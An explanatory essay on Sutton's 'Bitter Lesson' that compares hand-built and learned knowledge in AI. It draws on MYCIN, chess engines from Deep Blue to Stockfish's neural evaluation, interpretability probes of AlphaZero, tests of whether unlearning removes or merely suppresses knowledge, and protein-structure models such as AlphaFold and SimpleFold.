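# General learning methods and hand-built, interpretable knowledge in AI: capability, interpretability and the removal of unwanted patterns

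## Sutton's argument for general methods, and the questions it raises

Researchers have built capable artificial intelligence (AI) programs in two broad ways. In the older one, people supply hand-built knowledge by writing down what they know about a subject as rules, features to look for, or assumptions about its structure. In the other, they use a general learning method, such as search or neural network training, that works across many subjects and improves with more computation. General methods now lead in most of the field on capability, meaning how well a system performs. They do worse on interpretability, the degree to which a person can see how a system reaches its outputs and predict what it will do, and they can pick up patterns that nobody wanted. The best-known case for general methods is a short essay published in March 2019 by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for work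 on learning from reward.

### Written rules and trained weights

MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, is a clear example of the older way. A doctor answered its questions about a patient with an infection, and it printed the likely organisms and a choice of antibiotics. Its builders kept the knowledge base of medical rules strictly separate from the inference engine, the general code that applied them.

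*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) reproduces a session in which an expert used a second program, TEIRESIAS, to correct MYCIN. The expert disagreed with MYCIN's listing of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* as a possible cause of a bloodstream infection. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule responsible, Rule 184: if the organism's category is unknown, and it is a gram-negative rod that can live with or without oxygen, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas*. The expert accepted the rule but thought MYCIN should have determined the category. Two existing rules could have supplied it, but neither applied to this patient, so the knowledge base lacked a rule. The expert typed one in near-English and corrected TEIRESIAS's first interpretation of it, which was wrong. Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule beforehand, so the conditions were favorable, but a doctor who could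 not program could have carried out every step of the repair.

Written rules can still leave a lot unexplained. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the book by MYCIN's builders about the project, lists seven kinds of association that the program's rules do not distinguish, including chance, cause and definition. A reader could see that one fact counted as evidence for another without learning why. William Clancey, who worked on the program, once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". More than a decade later, he decided that the accurate label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

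A neural network has no such printout. It consists of layers of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a weight, a number set during training. For any given input, the network uses the weights to compute further numbers, called activations, layer by layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, so that an image model comes to detect edges in its first layers and faces or objects in deeper ones, without anyone having coded either. Large models are trained in stages. Pretraining, the first stage, runs over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. Fine-tuning is later, shorter training that adjusts behaviour, using chosen examples or rewards for good outputs. People supply the data and the training procedure, but the knowledge ends up spread across the weights. When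 the model errs, its developers usually cannot find and correct a faulty rule, so they train it further and test whether the outputs improve.

### The essay step by step

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) starts from the fact that the price of computation had been falling exponentially for decades. Sutton argues that most researchers work as if the amount of computation available to them were constant, in which case building in what they know would be nearly the only way to improve a program. Built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available. The hand-built program cannot make much use of it, and progress levels off. An approach based on search (trying out many possibilities and keeping the best) or on learning then overtakes it. These are the two techniques that in Sutton's view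 seem to scale without limit.

Sutton's evidence is historical. He points to chess, where Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by massive search, and to Go two decades later. In a speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA in the 1970s, methods that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, which were more statistical and did much more computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors and shape models with networks whose built-in structure is little more than convolution, the use of one small filter across a whole image. Sutton chose these cases himself, gives each a paragraph at most and does not count cases that went the other way, so they support a tendency but cannot establish a law.

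The essay argues that hand-built systems level off because the world is endlessly complex, so no list of its contents is ever complete, and because special knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to combine with general methods. *Verification, The Key to AI* (Sutton, 2001) gives an older explanation, based on early chess programs that were told what kind of move to make in each kind of position. As programmers added more advice, the rules interacted in unexpected ways and the programs needed constant maintenance. If only people can check a system's knowledge, that knowledge cannot grow beyond what people can monitor. In a note written the day before, Sutton (2001) sketched an alternative in which a robot with routines for trying to sit down can test and improve its own chair detector, without a person to label the chairs. Sutton's remedy was thus a machine that checks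 its own knowledge, which is different from a machine that people can read.

Relying on hand-built knowledge is sensible as long as computation is scarce. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the long dominance of explicit rules to this scarcity. Such rules simplify a problem much as a traffic light does: a driver at a junction cannot work out the path of every nearby car, so the light does much of that computation for the driver.

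### A weak reading and a strong one

Readers have taken two claims from Sutton's essay. ICLR Blogposts' *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* calls them "soft" and "hard". The soft claim is that approaches that rely on built-in human knowledge have historically lost to those that rely on computation, while the hard claim is that scale is all you need. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces that slogan to the essay's reception and argues that scale is necessary but cannot by itself explain recent progress.

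The weak reading of Sutton's argument is compatible with a good deal of specialisation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts this reading and adds that needing less knowledge of proteins to build a protein-folding system is no reason to stop building systems that work only on proteins.

Measurements of language models are evidence against the strong reading and somewhat favour the weak one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of two designs: the LSTM, a standard choice before 2017, and the transformer, which most leading models now use. They compared how much computation each needed to reach a given prediction loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach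 a harder one. Extrapolating to the amounts of computation used in 2023, they attribute 88% of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose value grows with computation: the move to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The extrapolation is long, since their largest transformer had about 29 million parameters. If it holds, human invention mattered a great deal, and the most important inventions were general ones that help more as computation increases.

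The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, posted about a week after Sutton's essay, rejected even the weak reading as an account of what people do. He pointed out that people design convolutional networks to recognise an object anywhere in the frame, and also assemble and label the training images. Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because the human work has moved elsewhere. The point is fair, but Sutton had already allowed for convolution. Brooks and Sutton differ on whether a broad assumption about images belongs in the same class as a rule about stop signs, and Sutton gives no measure of how much built-in knowledge is too much.

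Brooks also objected that Moore's law, the steady growth in what a chip can do, was slowing. But the computation used for notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. A doubling every two years would give only about 1.4-fold a year, so much of the growth must have come from buying more hardware and running it for longer. Sutton's argument relies on falling prices for computation, and rising spending is a less dependable source of growth.

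The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen observes that "ultimately" in Sutton's argument could mean five years or a hundred, and that hybrids of expert knowledge and heavy computation often win in the meantime. Nielsen treats the lesson as a heuristic to keep in mind while testing what works. The historical record doesn't support giving it much more weight than that.

### How an assumption can help early and limit later

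Two invented learning curves, which plot error against the number of training examples n, show the mechanism. Suppose the general method's error is 10/√n, and the error of the structured method, which has a built-in assumption, is 2/√n + 0.05. The assumption might be that a relationship is a straight line when it is in fact slightly curved. This rules out many wrong answers, so the method needs fewer examples, and the 10 becomes a 2. It also rules out the exactly right answer, which adds 0.05 to the error however much data there is.

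| Training examples (n) | General method: 10/√n | Structured method: 2/√n + 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 25,600 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.052 |

The curves meet where 8/√n = 0.05, which gives √n = 160 and n = 25,600. A researcher whose project never gets past 10,000 examples will find the structured method more accurate in every comparison. At a million examples, the structured method's error is five times the general method's, and nearly all of that error comes from the assumption.

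Everything turns on the 0.05. Halve it, and the crossing moves out to 102,400 examples. Set it to zero, because the assumption is exactly true, and the curves never cross: the structured method then matches the general one with a twenty-fifth of the data at every size. Sutton's plateau therefore depends on a factual premise, that what people build in is usually a little wrong. (The example counts data where Sutton counts computation. The two tend to rise together, since a larger computing budget allows training on more examples.)

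In practice, the learning curves of different methods sometimes cross. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, reports crossings in 15 of 36 cases. It also describes a comparison over 294 datasets in which non-linear methods, which assume less than linear ones, did better on large datasets, but cites other papers that suggest curves do not cross. Crossings can make successive halving less reliable. This procedure tries many methods on a little data, drops the worse half and repeats with more data. In experiments with the database *LCDB 1.1* (2025), it almost always picked the best or second-best method when the methods' curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when crossings were common. Starting from 59 training examples narrowed the difference.

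### Why the argument bears on interpretability

The expert could repair MYCIN because the faulty inference was a numbered rule written in words. TEIRESIAS displayed the rules that the inference engine had run, so its explanation was faithful, meaning that it described what the program actually computed. Training does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the strategies the company's models learn "arrive inscrutable to us". If general methods win, more and more of the knowledge in use will be knowledge that nobody wrote down, and someone will have to find it before anyone can check it or correct it directly. Researchers can look for it in a finished model, which is called post-hoc interpretation, or build and train the model so that its inner parts are readable from the start, which makes it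 interpretable by design.

This inference depends on three assumptions. The first is that testing a model from outside is not enough. Developers do correct models by further training without locating the source of an error, and that may suffice when the error shows up reliably in tests. The case for looking inside is strongest when a fault appears only on inputs nobody thought to try. The second assumption is that a person could follow the learned knowledge once it was found, which is doubtful if the world is as irreducibly complex as Sutton holds. The third is that hand-built systems stay readable as they grow, but Sutton complained in 2001 that people could no longer keep up with the large rule bases they maintained.

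### Removal and suppression

Developers can correct a model by removal at the source, which takes away the data, reward or internal structure that produces an unwanted pattern, or by suppression, which stops the pattern from showing but leaves its cause in place. The two can look identical on the inputs a developer tests. The difference matters most in unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose particular knowledge without retraining it from scratch. Researchers have three ways to look for this difference.

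Changing the prompt can recover facts that a language model was trained to unlearn. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tested a model trained to unlearn facts about fictitious authors. The researchers asked it for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City, then asked again and supplied the opening words of the answer, up to the name. With those words supplied, the model gave the right name far more often, with leakage of about 0.9. Unlearning had mostly disrupted the form of the reply and left the name largely intact.

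They can also run a relearning test, which means training the model a little further. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, applied six unlearning methods to Yi-6B, an open language model. One method cut accuracy on the targeted material from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the training settings. A single round of fine-tuning on that material brought accuracy back to about 77%. This doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived, because fine-tuning on the forgotten material could simply teach it again. A better test compares the unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. If the unlearned model learns the material much faster, some of the knowledge had remained. Xu and colleagues also found that accuracy recovered after training on unrelated text. That recovery was slower, but it is harder to explain as new learning.

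The remaining test is to inspect the model's internals. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, examined 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers. They identified the internal features specific to the forgotten class and moved them back towards their values in the original model, which restored the right answer for most methods. One classifier, retrained without bird pictures from a pretrained starting point, had fallen to 0% accuracy on birds, and the procedure raised it to 99.6%. Accuracy stayed at 0% in a classifier whose unlearning method had wiped and reset whole layers. Because the procedure copies in values from the original model and amplifies them, a restored answer proves that the later layers can still use the signal, but it is weaker evidence that the unlearned model still produces that signal unaided.

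Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, removed much of this ambiguity by using a network small enough to trace completely. They trained it to stop reporting one feature, B, until its output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance, scoring 0.505 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Restoring a single number, the output's bias, raised the score to 0.815. Another intervention also reactivated the output, but it responded more strongly to inputs that lacked B and scored 0.159. A reactivated output therefore counts as recovery only if it stays inactive on inputs without B. They also found that a failed probe can wrongly suggest B is gone. When further training could change the network's internal representation, a simple probe (a separate predictor that reads the activations) fell almost to chance, but more flexible predictors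 still detected traces of B.

One sound recovery by any of these routes is therefore enough to show that a pattern was suppressed rather than removed. A failed attempt shows only that one particular prompt, round of training or probe did not find the pattern, so confidence in its removal has to come from many such failures or from knowing that the model was never trained on the material.

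## Chess and Go programs: from written evaluation rules to learned ones

Chess is the first example in Sutton's essay, and playing strength in chess is unusually easy to measure because programs can play each other tens of thousands of times. Over about 25 years, programmers replaced the written evaluation rules, which held most of a chess program's human knowledge, with learned ones, first in new programs and then in the strongest existing one.

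### How a chess program chooses a move

A conventional program has two parts, a search and an evaluation function. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Where it stops, the evaluation function estimates which side stands better and gives the estimate as a number, usually measured in pawns. The program then works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side picks its best move.

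If White plays move A, Black can choose between replies worth +0.5 and −1.0 to White. If White plays move B, the replies are worth +0.2 and +0.3. Black would choose −1.0 after A and +0.2 after B, so White plays B. Alpha-beta search, the standard method, skips lines that cannot change the choice. If it has already found that B guarantees +0.2, it can reject A as soon as it finds the reply worth −1.0, without examining the other reply.

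A basic search needs little more than the rules. A program's chess knowledge is mainly in its evaluation, because a program that cannot search to the end of the game has to estimate how good unfinished positions are.

### Deep Blue as a hybrid

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. Nielsen points out that it also evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many based on deep knowledge of chess. Some features came from experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost.

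One feature scored rooks whose own pawns stood in their way. A rook is strong on an open file, a column of the board without pawns, because it can travel the whole length. A pawn of its own side blocks it, but pawns capture diagonally, so a pawn that can take an enemy pawn can leave the file. With a white rook on a1, a white pawn on a4 and a black pawn on b5, White can capture on b5 and clear the rook's path. Deep Blue's builders called such a pawn "levering" and gave the rook behind it about half the value of an unblocked file, where a cruder rule would give it nothing. The program therefore had a reason to keep the rook there and delay the capture. According to the builders, this feature was critical in Game 2 of the match, which Deep Blue won.

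The chip designers had similar priorities. Their slides for Hot Chips, a chip design conference, list speed as "secondary" and set the goal of including every evaluation term from chess books. The designers also planned connections for extra hardware so that the team could add terms if new weaknesses appeared. Hsu (1999) adds in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* that speed still mattered and that each chip searched at least 2 million positions a second.

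Sutton credits the victory to massive, deep search and counts the researchers who relied on human understanding of chess among the losers. Nielsen's description of the machine as a hybrid fits better. Nobody played the match without the 8,000 features, so it cannot show that search alone would have been enough. It supports the narrower claim that a very large search with added knowledge did better than knowledge used as a substitute for search.

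Nielsen also guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the self-taught methods of the late 2010s would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. That is plausible, given how much computation those methods used. Sutton says "ultimately" without saying when, so his claim was no reason for a team in the 1990s to leave the features out. Results over the next two decades fit his view better.

### AlphaZero learns from its own games

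AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had no written evaluation rules. In December 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that they gave it only the rules of each game. Its neural network takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A general method called Monte Carlo tree search uses both to explore one line of play after another, favoring moves that have a high probability, have led to good positions, or have had few tries. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which is usually better than p.

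Training starts from random weights. AlphaZero plays against itself, and each finished game supplies a result z of −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the weights, written θ, to reduce this quantity:

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast. If v was 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The second penalises a gap between the network's move probabilities and the search's. If there are two legal moves, and the search gives them 80% and 20% while the network gives them 30% and 70%, this term is about 1.03. It would fall to 0.50 if the network matched the search. The last term keeps the weights small. Each round of training moves the network's first guess towards what the search found by looking ahead, and the next search starts from a better guess. The program produces all its own data, which is possible in few subjects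 outside games.

Google used 5,000 of its specialised AI chips to generate AlphaZero's training games for chess, and training took about nine hours. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, a leading free program with an evaluation written and tuned by experts, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It searched about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Both programs used 44 ordinary processor cores, but AlphaZero also had four of the specialised chips, so the match compares two whole systems and cannot show how much of the difference came from the evaluation.

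The Go result is more relevant to built-in knowledge. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change the value of the position, and AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, used this symmetry to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero didn't use it, because chess lacks the symmetry, and still won 61% of its games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. The symmetry holds exactly in Go, so the result shows that enough self-play can make up for leaving out a correct assumption, not that the assumption did harm.

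### Stockfish replaces its evaluation

Stockfish's developers later ran a cleaner test. In August 2020, as *Introducing NNUE evaluation* describes, they added a small neural network that did the same job as the written evaluation inside the same alpha-beta search. A typical move changes only part of the network's calculation, so an ordinary processor can update it quickly. In 60,000 games against the version with the written evaluation, the new version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, scoring 63% of the points with draws counted as half. On the Elo scale, a score s corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(s/(1 − s)), which here gives 93 points.

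The networks kept improving. *SF wiki exploration*, a post on the chess site Lichess, quotes Stockfish documentation that puts the written evaluation about 250 Elo behind the network, a gap that gives the network an expected score of about 81%. By 2023 the program used the old code only in positions that one side had almost won on material (the total value of the pieces), where the code's speed outweighed its inaccuracy. In July of that year the developers deleted it, which removed about a quarter of the program's code. Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation* reports three tests of 100,000 games each, in which the deletion lowered the program's rating by between 1.7 and 2.4 Elo.

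That loss of about 2 points is a poor measure of the value of written chess knowledge, because the network was already doing nearly all the evaluation. The gaps of 93 and 250 points are better measures. The developers had kept the old evaluation for five releases partly because they hoped it would suggest new inputs for the network or improvements to the search, but they reported that it did not.

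People still design much of Stockfish, especially its search. Alpha-beta is a general idea, but Stockfish's version relies on many refinements that people devised for chess, and it would not work for Go unchanged. Hand-chosen features have also returned as inputs to the network, though training determines how much each one counts. Stockfish 18, released in 2026, added inputs that mark threatened pieces. Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns and dropped some of the threat inputs as redundant. Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 Elo over its predecessor and Stockfish 19 up to 44, though other changes contributed.

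Much of the knowledge in Stockfish's network now comes indirectly from self-play, because the developers train it on billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a self-taught program like AlphaZero. Stockfish still leads the engine tournaments, and Leela was the challenger in most major finals around the release of Stockfish 16 in 2023. The record therefore favours Sutton on the evaluation but Nielsen on the program as a whole, since a hybrid is still on top almost 30 years after Deep Blue.

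### What the change cost in readability

A programmer can see how much of a written evaluation's score comes from material, king safety or mobility, and can change one term if it is wrong, but a learned network has no such terms to correct.

Players disagreed about how much this mattered. In the forum thread *Stockfish removes classical evaluation* (2023), one contributor wrote that the written evaluation had never produced human-like play, and that students could rewrite the textbooks if better play broke old principles. Another replied that the old terms corresponded to strategic factors players already knew, so comparing the old evaluation with the stronger network could help a player discover patterns. The same contributor said that grandmasters found this method useful.

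Both had a point. The change removed terms that people could read, but even with those terms, no one could follow the whole calculation behind a move, because it depended on the scores of millions of positions.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

Written evaluation rules later helped researchers interpret learned ones. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, using the components of Stockfish 8's written evaluation and 116 concepts they coded themselves. AlphaZero is a demanding test because it had never seen a human game, so any human concept in its network must have come from playing chess.

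For each concept, they trained a linear probe, which estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the activations in one layer. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on others, and repeated this for every layer and for many stages of the network's training. They also ran probes on the raw input and on an untrained network, to check whether training had made the concept easier to read.

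Probes could detect many concepts in the network after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Their accuracy typically rose through the first ten or so of the network's 20 main layers and then levelled off. In a separate analysis, the researchers predicted AlphaZero's estimate v from the difference between the two sides in the number of each piece. The resulting piece values, measured in pawns, approached those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, judged games between versions from different stages of training before seeing the other results. He found that an early version misjudged material and that later ones mainly improved in king safety, which matches the order in which these ideas gained weight in the probe results.

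*AlphaZero* (2018), a blog post by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a program that appears to value material less than usual and gives up pieces for long-term gains. This style is compatible with the familiar piece values because those values are averages over many positions, while a sacrifice depends on the details of one position.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues also found that some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, became harder to read from the activations as AlphaZero grew stronger, and they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in a different network that plays at grandmaster level.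 The paper's methods detected human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the network's early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones. Human concepts may therefore be least able to describe the layers closest to a network's decision.

### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for knowledge encoded in AlphaZero that people lack. They took one chosen and one rejected line of play from its search and recorded the activations along both. They then tried to find a concept vector, a set of weights that gives the chosen line a higher score at each step while keeping as many weights as possible at zero. In a toy case with two activations, the chosen line might have (3, 1) and the rejected line (1, 1). The vector (1, 0) scores them 3 and 1, and ignores the second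 activation because it is the same in both lines.

This produced many useless candidates, which the researchers filtered in two steps. First, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and tested it on new ones. They kept a concept only if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. Then they kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 in every 1,000 candidates passed both steps.

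Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, with each working on three or four. They first solved about four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles and attempted new ones. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
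|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a published standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because scores change by whole puzzles and this pattern of changes implies an error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that error.

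Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. The puzzles varied in difficulty, and the lesson may only have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. The test on the weaker version of AlphaZero included a comparison with random positions to rule out this kind of general improvement, but the test on the grandmasters did not. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have made the result much easier to interpret.

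In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In the main line, AlphaZero then gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that would lose without that pawn move. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Schut and colleagues could describe the concept only loosely, as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, and they warn that their description may miss part of it. The grandmaster had apparently learned some of the skill, but no written rule existed that another person could check or correct.

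## Protein structure and physics: when built-in knowledge keeps its value

Much of the knowledge in chess programs was approximate, such as Deep Blue's rule of giving half credit for a file blocked by a levering pawn. Physics supplies some knowledge that is exact. The energy of an isolated molecule does not change when the molecule turns, and more data will never reveal an exception. Protein data is also harder to get. Every experimental structure takes laboratory work, whereas AlphaZero could manage without being given the symmetry of the Go board because it could always play more games.

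### Two ways to respect a symmetry

If a molecule has one atom at the origin and another at (1, 0, 0), turning it by 90 degrees moves the second atom to (0, 1, 0). The energy must stay the same, a property called invariance. The force on the second atom must turn with the molecule, a property called equivariance, so a pull of (−2, 0, 0) becomes (0, −2, 0). A network that takes raw coordinates as input receives different numbers before and after the turn, and nothing in its design ensures that its predictions follow these rules.

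One remedy is to build the symmetry into the network. If the network receives only the distance between the atoms, which is 1 in both positions, it must give the same energy for both. Equivariant networks extend this idea to forces by using only operations whose output rotates with the input. A person can then predict, without testing, how the network's output will change when any molecule is rotated.

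The other remedy is data augmentation, in which developers train an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies until its answers roughly agree. This does not guarantee equivariance. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), a study of 410 image classifiers, reports that more data, larger models and better training improved learned equivariance more than a design change intended to improve it. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap was larger for images unlike the training data.

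### AlphaFold 2 and AlphaFold 3

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a network designed around physical and biological knowledge. The network's input includes an alignment of related sequences, because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution.

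The network uses this to build a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It updates each pair's entry using the entries that link both amino acids to a third. If A is 5 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart, so two sides of a triangle limit the length of the third. A later module treats each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and an orientation. It uses attention, an operation that lets each part of the input draw on the others, in a form whose result doesn't change when the whole protein is rotated.

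In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4). The next best method had an error of 2.8. AlphaFold 2 was trained on data from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of experimental structures. At the time, scientists had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, each of which had taken months or years. Jumper and colleagues then used a trained network to predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, kept the confident predictions, and trained again from scratch on these and the experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably, though the network was already highly accurate without it.

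AlphaFold 2 was a hybrid of learned and hand-built knowledge, as Deep Blue had been. The network learned constraints that earlier researchers had written into energy formulas, which is why the blogger lydianottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, counts it as a victory for Sutton's lesson. But the triangles and rigid bodies were still human choices about geometry.

AlphaFold 3 dropped much of this geometry. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024, *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*) wanted to predict proteins together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and rigid bodies designed for amino acids were awkward for arbitrary chemicals. They had also noticed that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's final module reduced accuracy only modestly. The module that replaced it starts from random atom coordinates and removes the noise step by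 step. It has no equivariant operations and is trained with random rotations instead. AlphaFold 3 kept the table of pairs, along with 48 blocks of processing much like those in AlphaFold 2.

AlphaFold 3 predicted both single proteins and contacts between proteins more accurately than AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained for protein complexes. The two systems differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of dropping equivariance, but AlphaFold 3's accuracy shows that a leading system can work without equivariance.

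The simpler design had drawbacks. The new model tended to predict compact structure in regions that have none, and Abramson and colleagues reduced this by adding AlphaFold-Multimer's predictions to the experimental training data, which ran to September 2021. They had also removed AlphaFold 2's training penalties for impossible chemistry. On a benchmark of 428 proteins bound to small molecules, 4.4% of predictions had a part that was the mirror image of the correct form, even though the input contained the correct form. On ten RNA structures from a later CASP round, the best entry with help from human experts still did better than the new model. Far fewer RNA structures than protein structures are known, so expert knowledge should stay useful longest for RNA, though ten cases are too few to confirm this.

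### SimpleFold and its training data

*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, goes further, with no alignments, table of pairs, triangle updates or equivariant modules. It consists of general-purpose transformer blocks trained on rotated copies of protein structures, and it generates atom coordinates from a sequence much as an image generator produces a picture from a text prompt. Some chemical knowledge is still built in. For example, a rule-based program supplies a reference shape for each amino acid, and in parts of the network atoms can attend only to atoms in nearby amino acids.

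The table gives average TM-scores for two standard sets of test proteins. TM-scores measure how well the overall shapes match, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | CAMEO22 (183 proteins) | CASP14 (70 proteins) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |

ESMFold is the fairest comparison with SimpleFold. Both replace alignments with a language model trained on protein sequences, but ESMFold keeps the table of pairs and the triangle updates. Their scores are close, and each leads on one test. AlphaFold 2's large lead on CASP14 is harder to interpret because it also had the alignments. SimpleFold's CASP14 score rose with size, from 0.611 at 100 million parameters to 0.720 at 3 billion, but the largest model was also trained on more than four times as much data as the others.

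Most of that data came from specialised models. The largest SimpleFold model learned from about 160,000 experimental structures and about 8.9 million predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. Predictions made up roughly 98% of its training structures, and still about 63% in the final stage, for which Wang and colleagues kept only the higher-quality data.

AlphaFold 2 also learned from predicted structures, but they were its own predictions and it didn't depend on them. SimpleFold learned much of its geometry from structures that triangle updates had helped to produce. Brooks complained that convolutional networks had only moved the human work elsewhere, and his complaint applies fairly strongly here. SimpleFold's scores are good evidence that a plain transformer can hold this knowledge once it exists, but much weaker evidence that one could have acquired it from the experimental structures alone.

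### Where plain learning nearly fails

Lattice field theory is a harder case for general methods. Physicists use it to calculate how fundamental particles interact, by representing space and time as a grid of points. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who argues that some problems in the field are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable when researchers enforce the problem's symmetries. Cranmer says that a network without these symmetries seems to need far more data and computation, perhaps exponentially more.

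Cranmer suggests exponential growth with a question mark, but there is good reason to suspect it. A molecule rotates as a whole, so three angles describe any rotation. In the theory of the strong nuclear force, a symmetry operation can act differently at every point of the grid. If each point had only two options, a grid of 100 points would have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, equivalent versions of the same field, and training on transformed copies could cover only a tiny fraction of them.

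Danilo Rezende of DeepMind agreed with Cranmer and proposed that Sutton's lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Chess fits this well, since nobody has an exact formula for king safety. Rezende also named protein folding as a field that had progressed by combining symmetries with learning. That was a fair description of AlphaFold 2, but AlphaFold 3 has since weakened the example.

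### Why data can replace knowledge

In *The value of conceptual knowledge*, Davies and Sankar (2026) work out mathematically when this kind of knowledge is worth having. Their example is a farmer who wants to learn the effects of two fertilisers. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, he can learn about both effects by testing them together in one trial.

Suppose his uncertainty about each effect and the random noise in a trial both have a variance of 1, and he knows the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. Their formulas then imply that one well-chosen trial lowers his average variance by 0.58, while a farmer who treats the effects as unrelated can expect a reduction of 0.25. After ten trials the reductions are about 0.87 and 0.83, and after 100 they differ by less than 0.001.

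The paper's four theorems generalise this:

- Knowing how the unknowns are related is worth more when a few common causes explain most of them. It is worth nothing when every cause matters equally.
- The value of this knowledge first rises with the amount of data, because the learner can study the important causes more precisely. It then falls, and with unlimited data it disappears.
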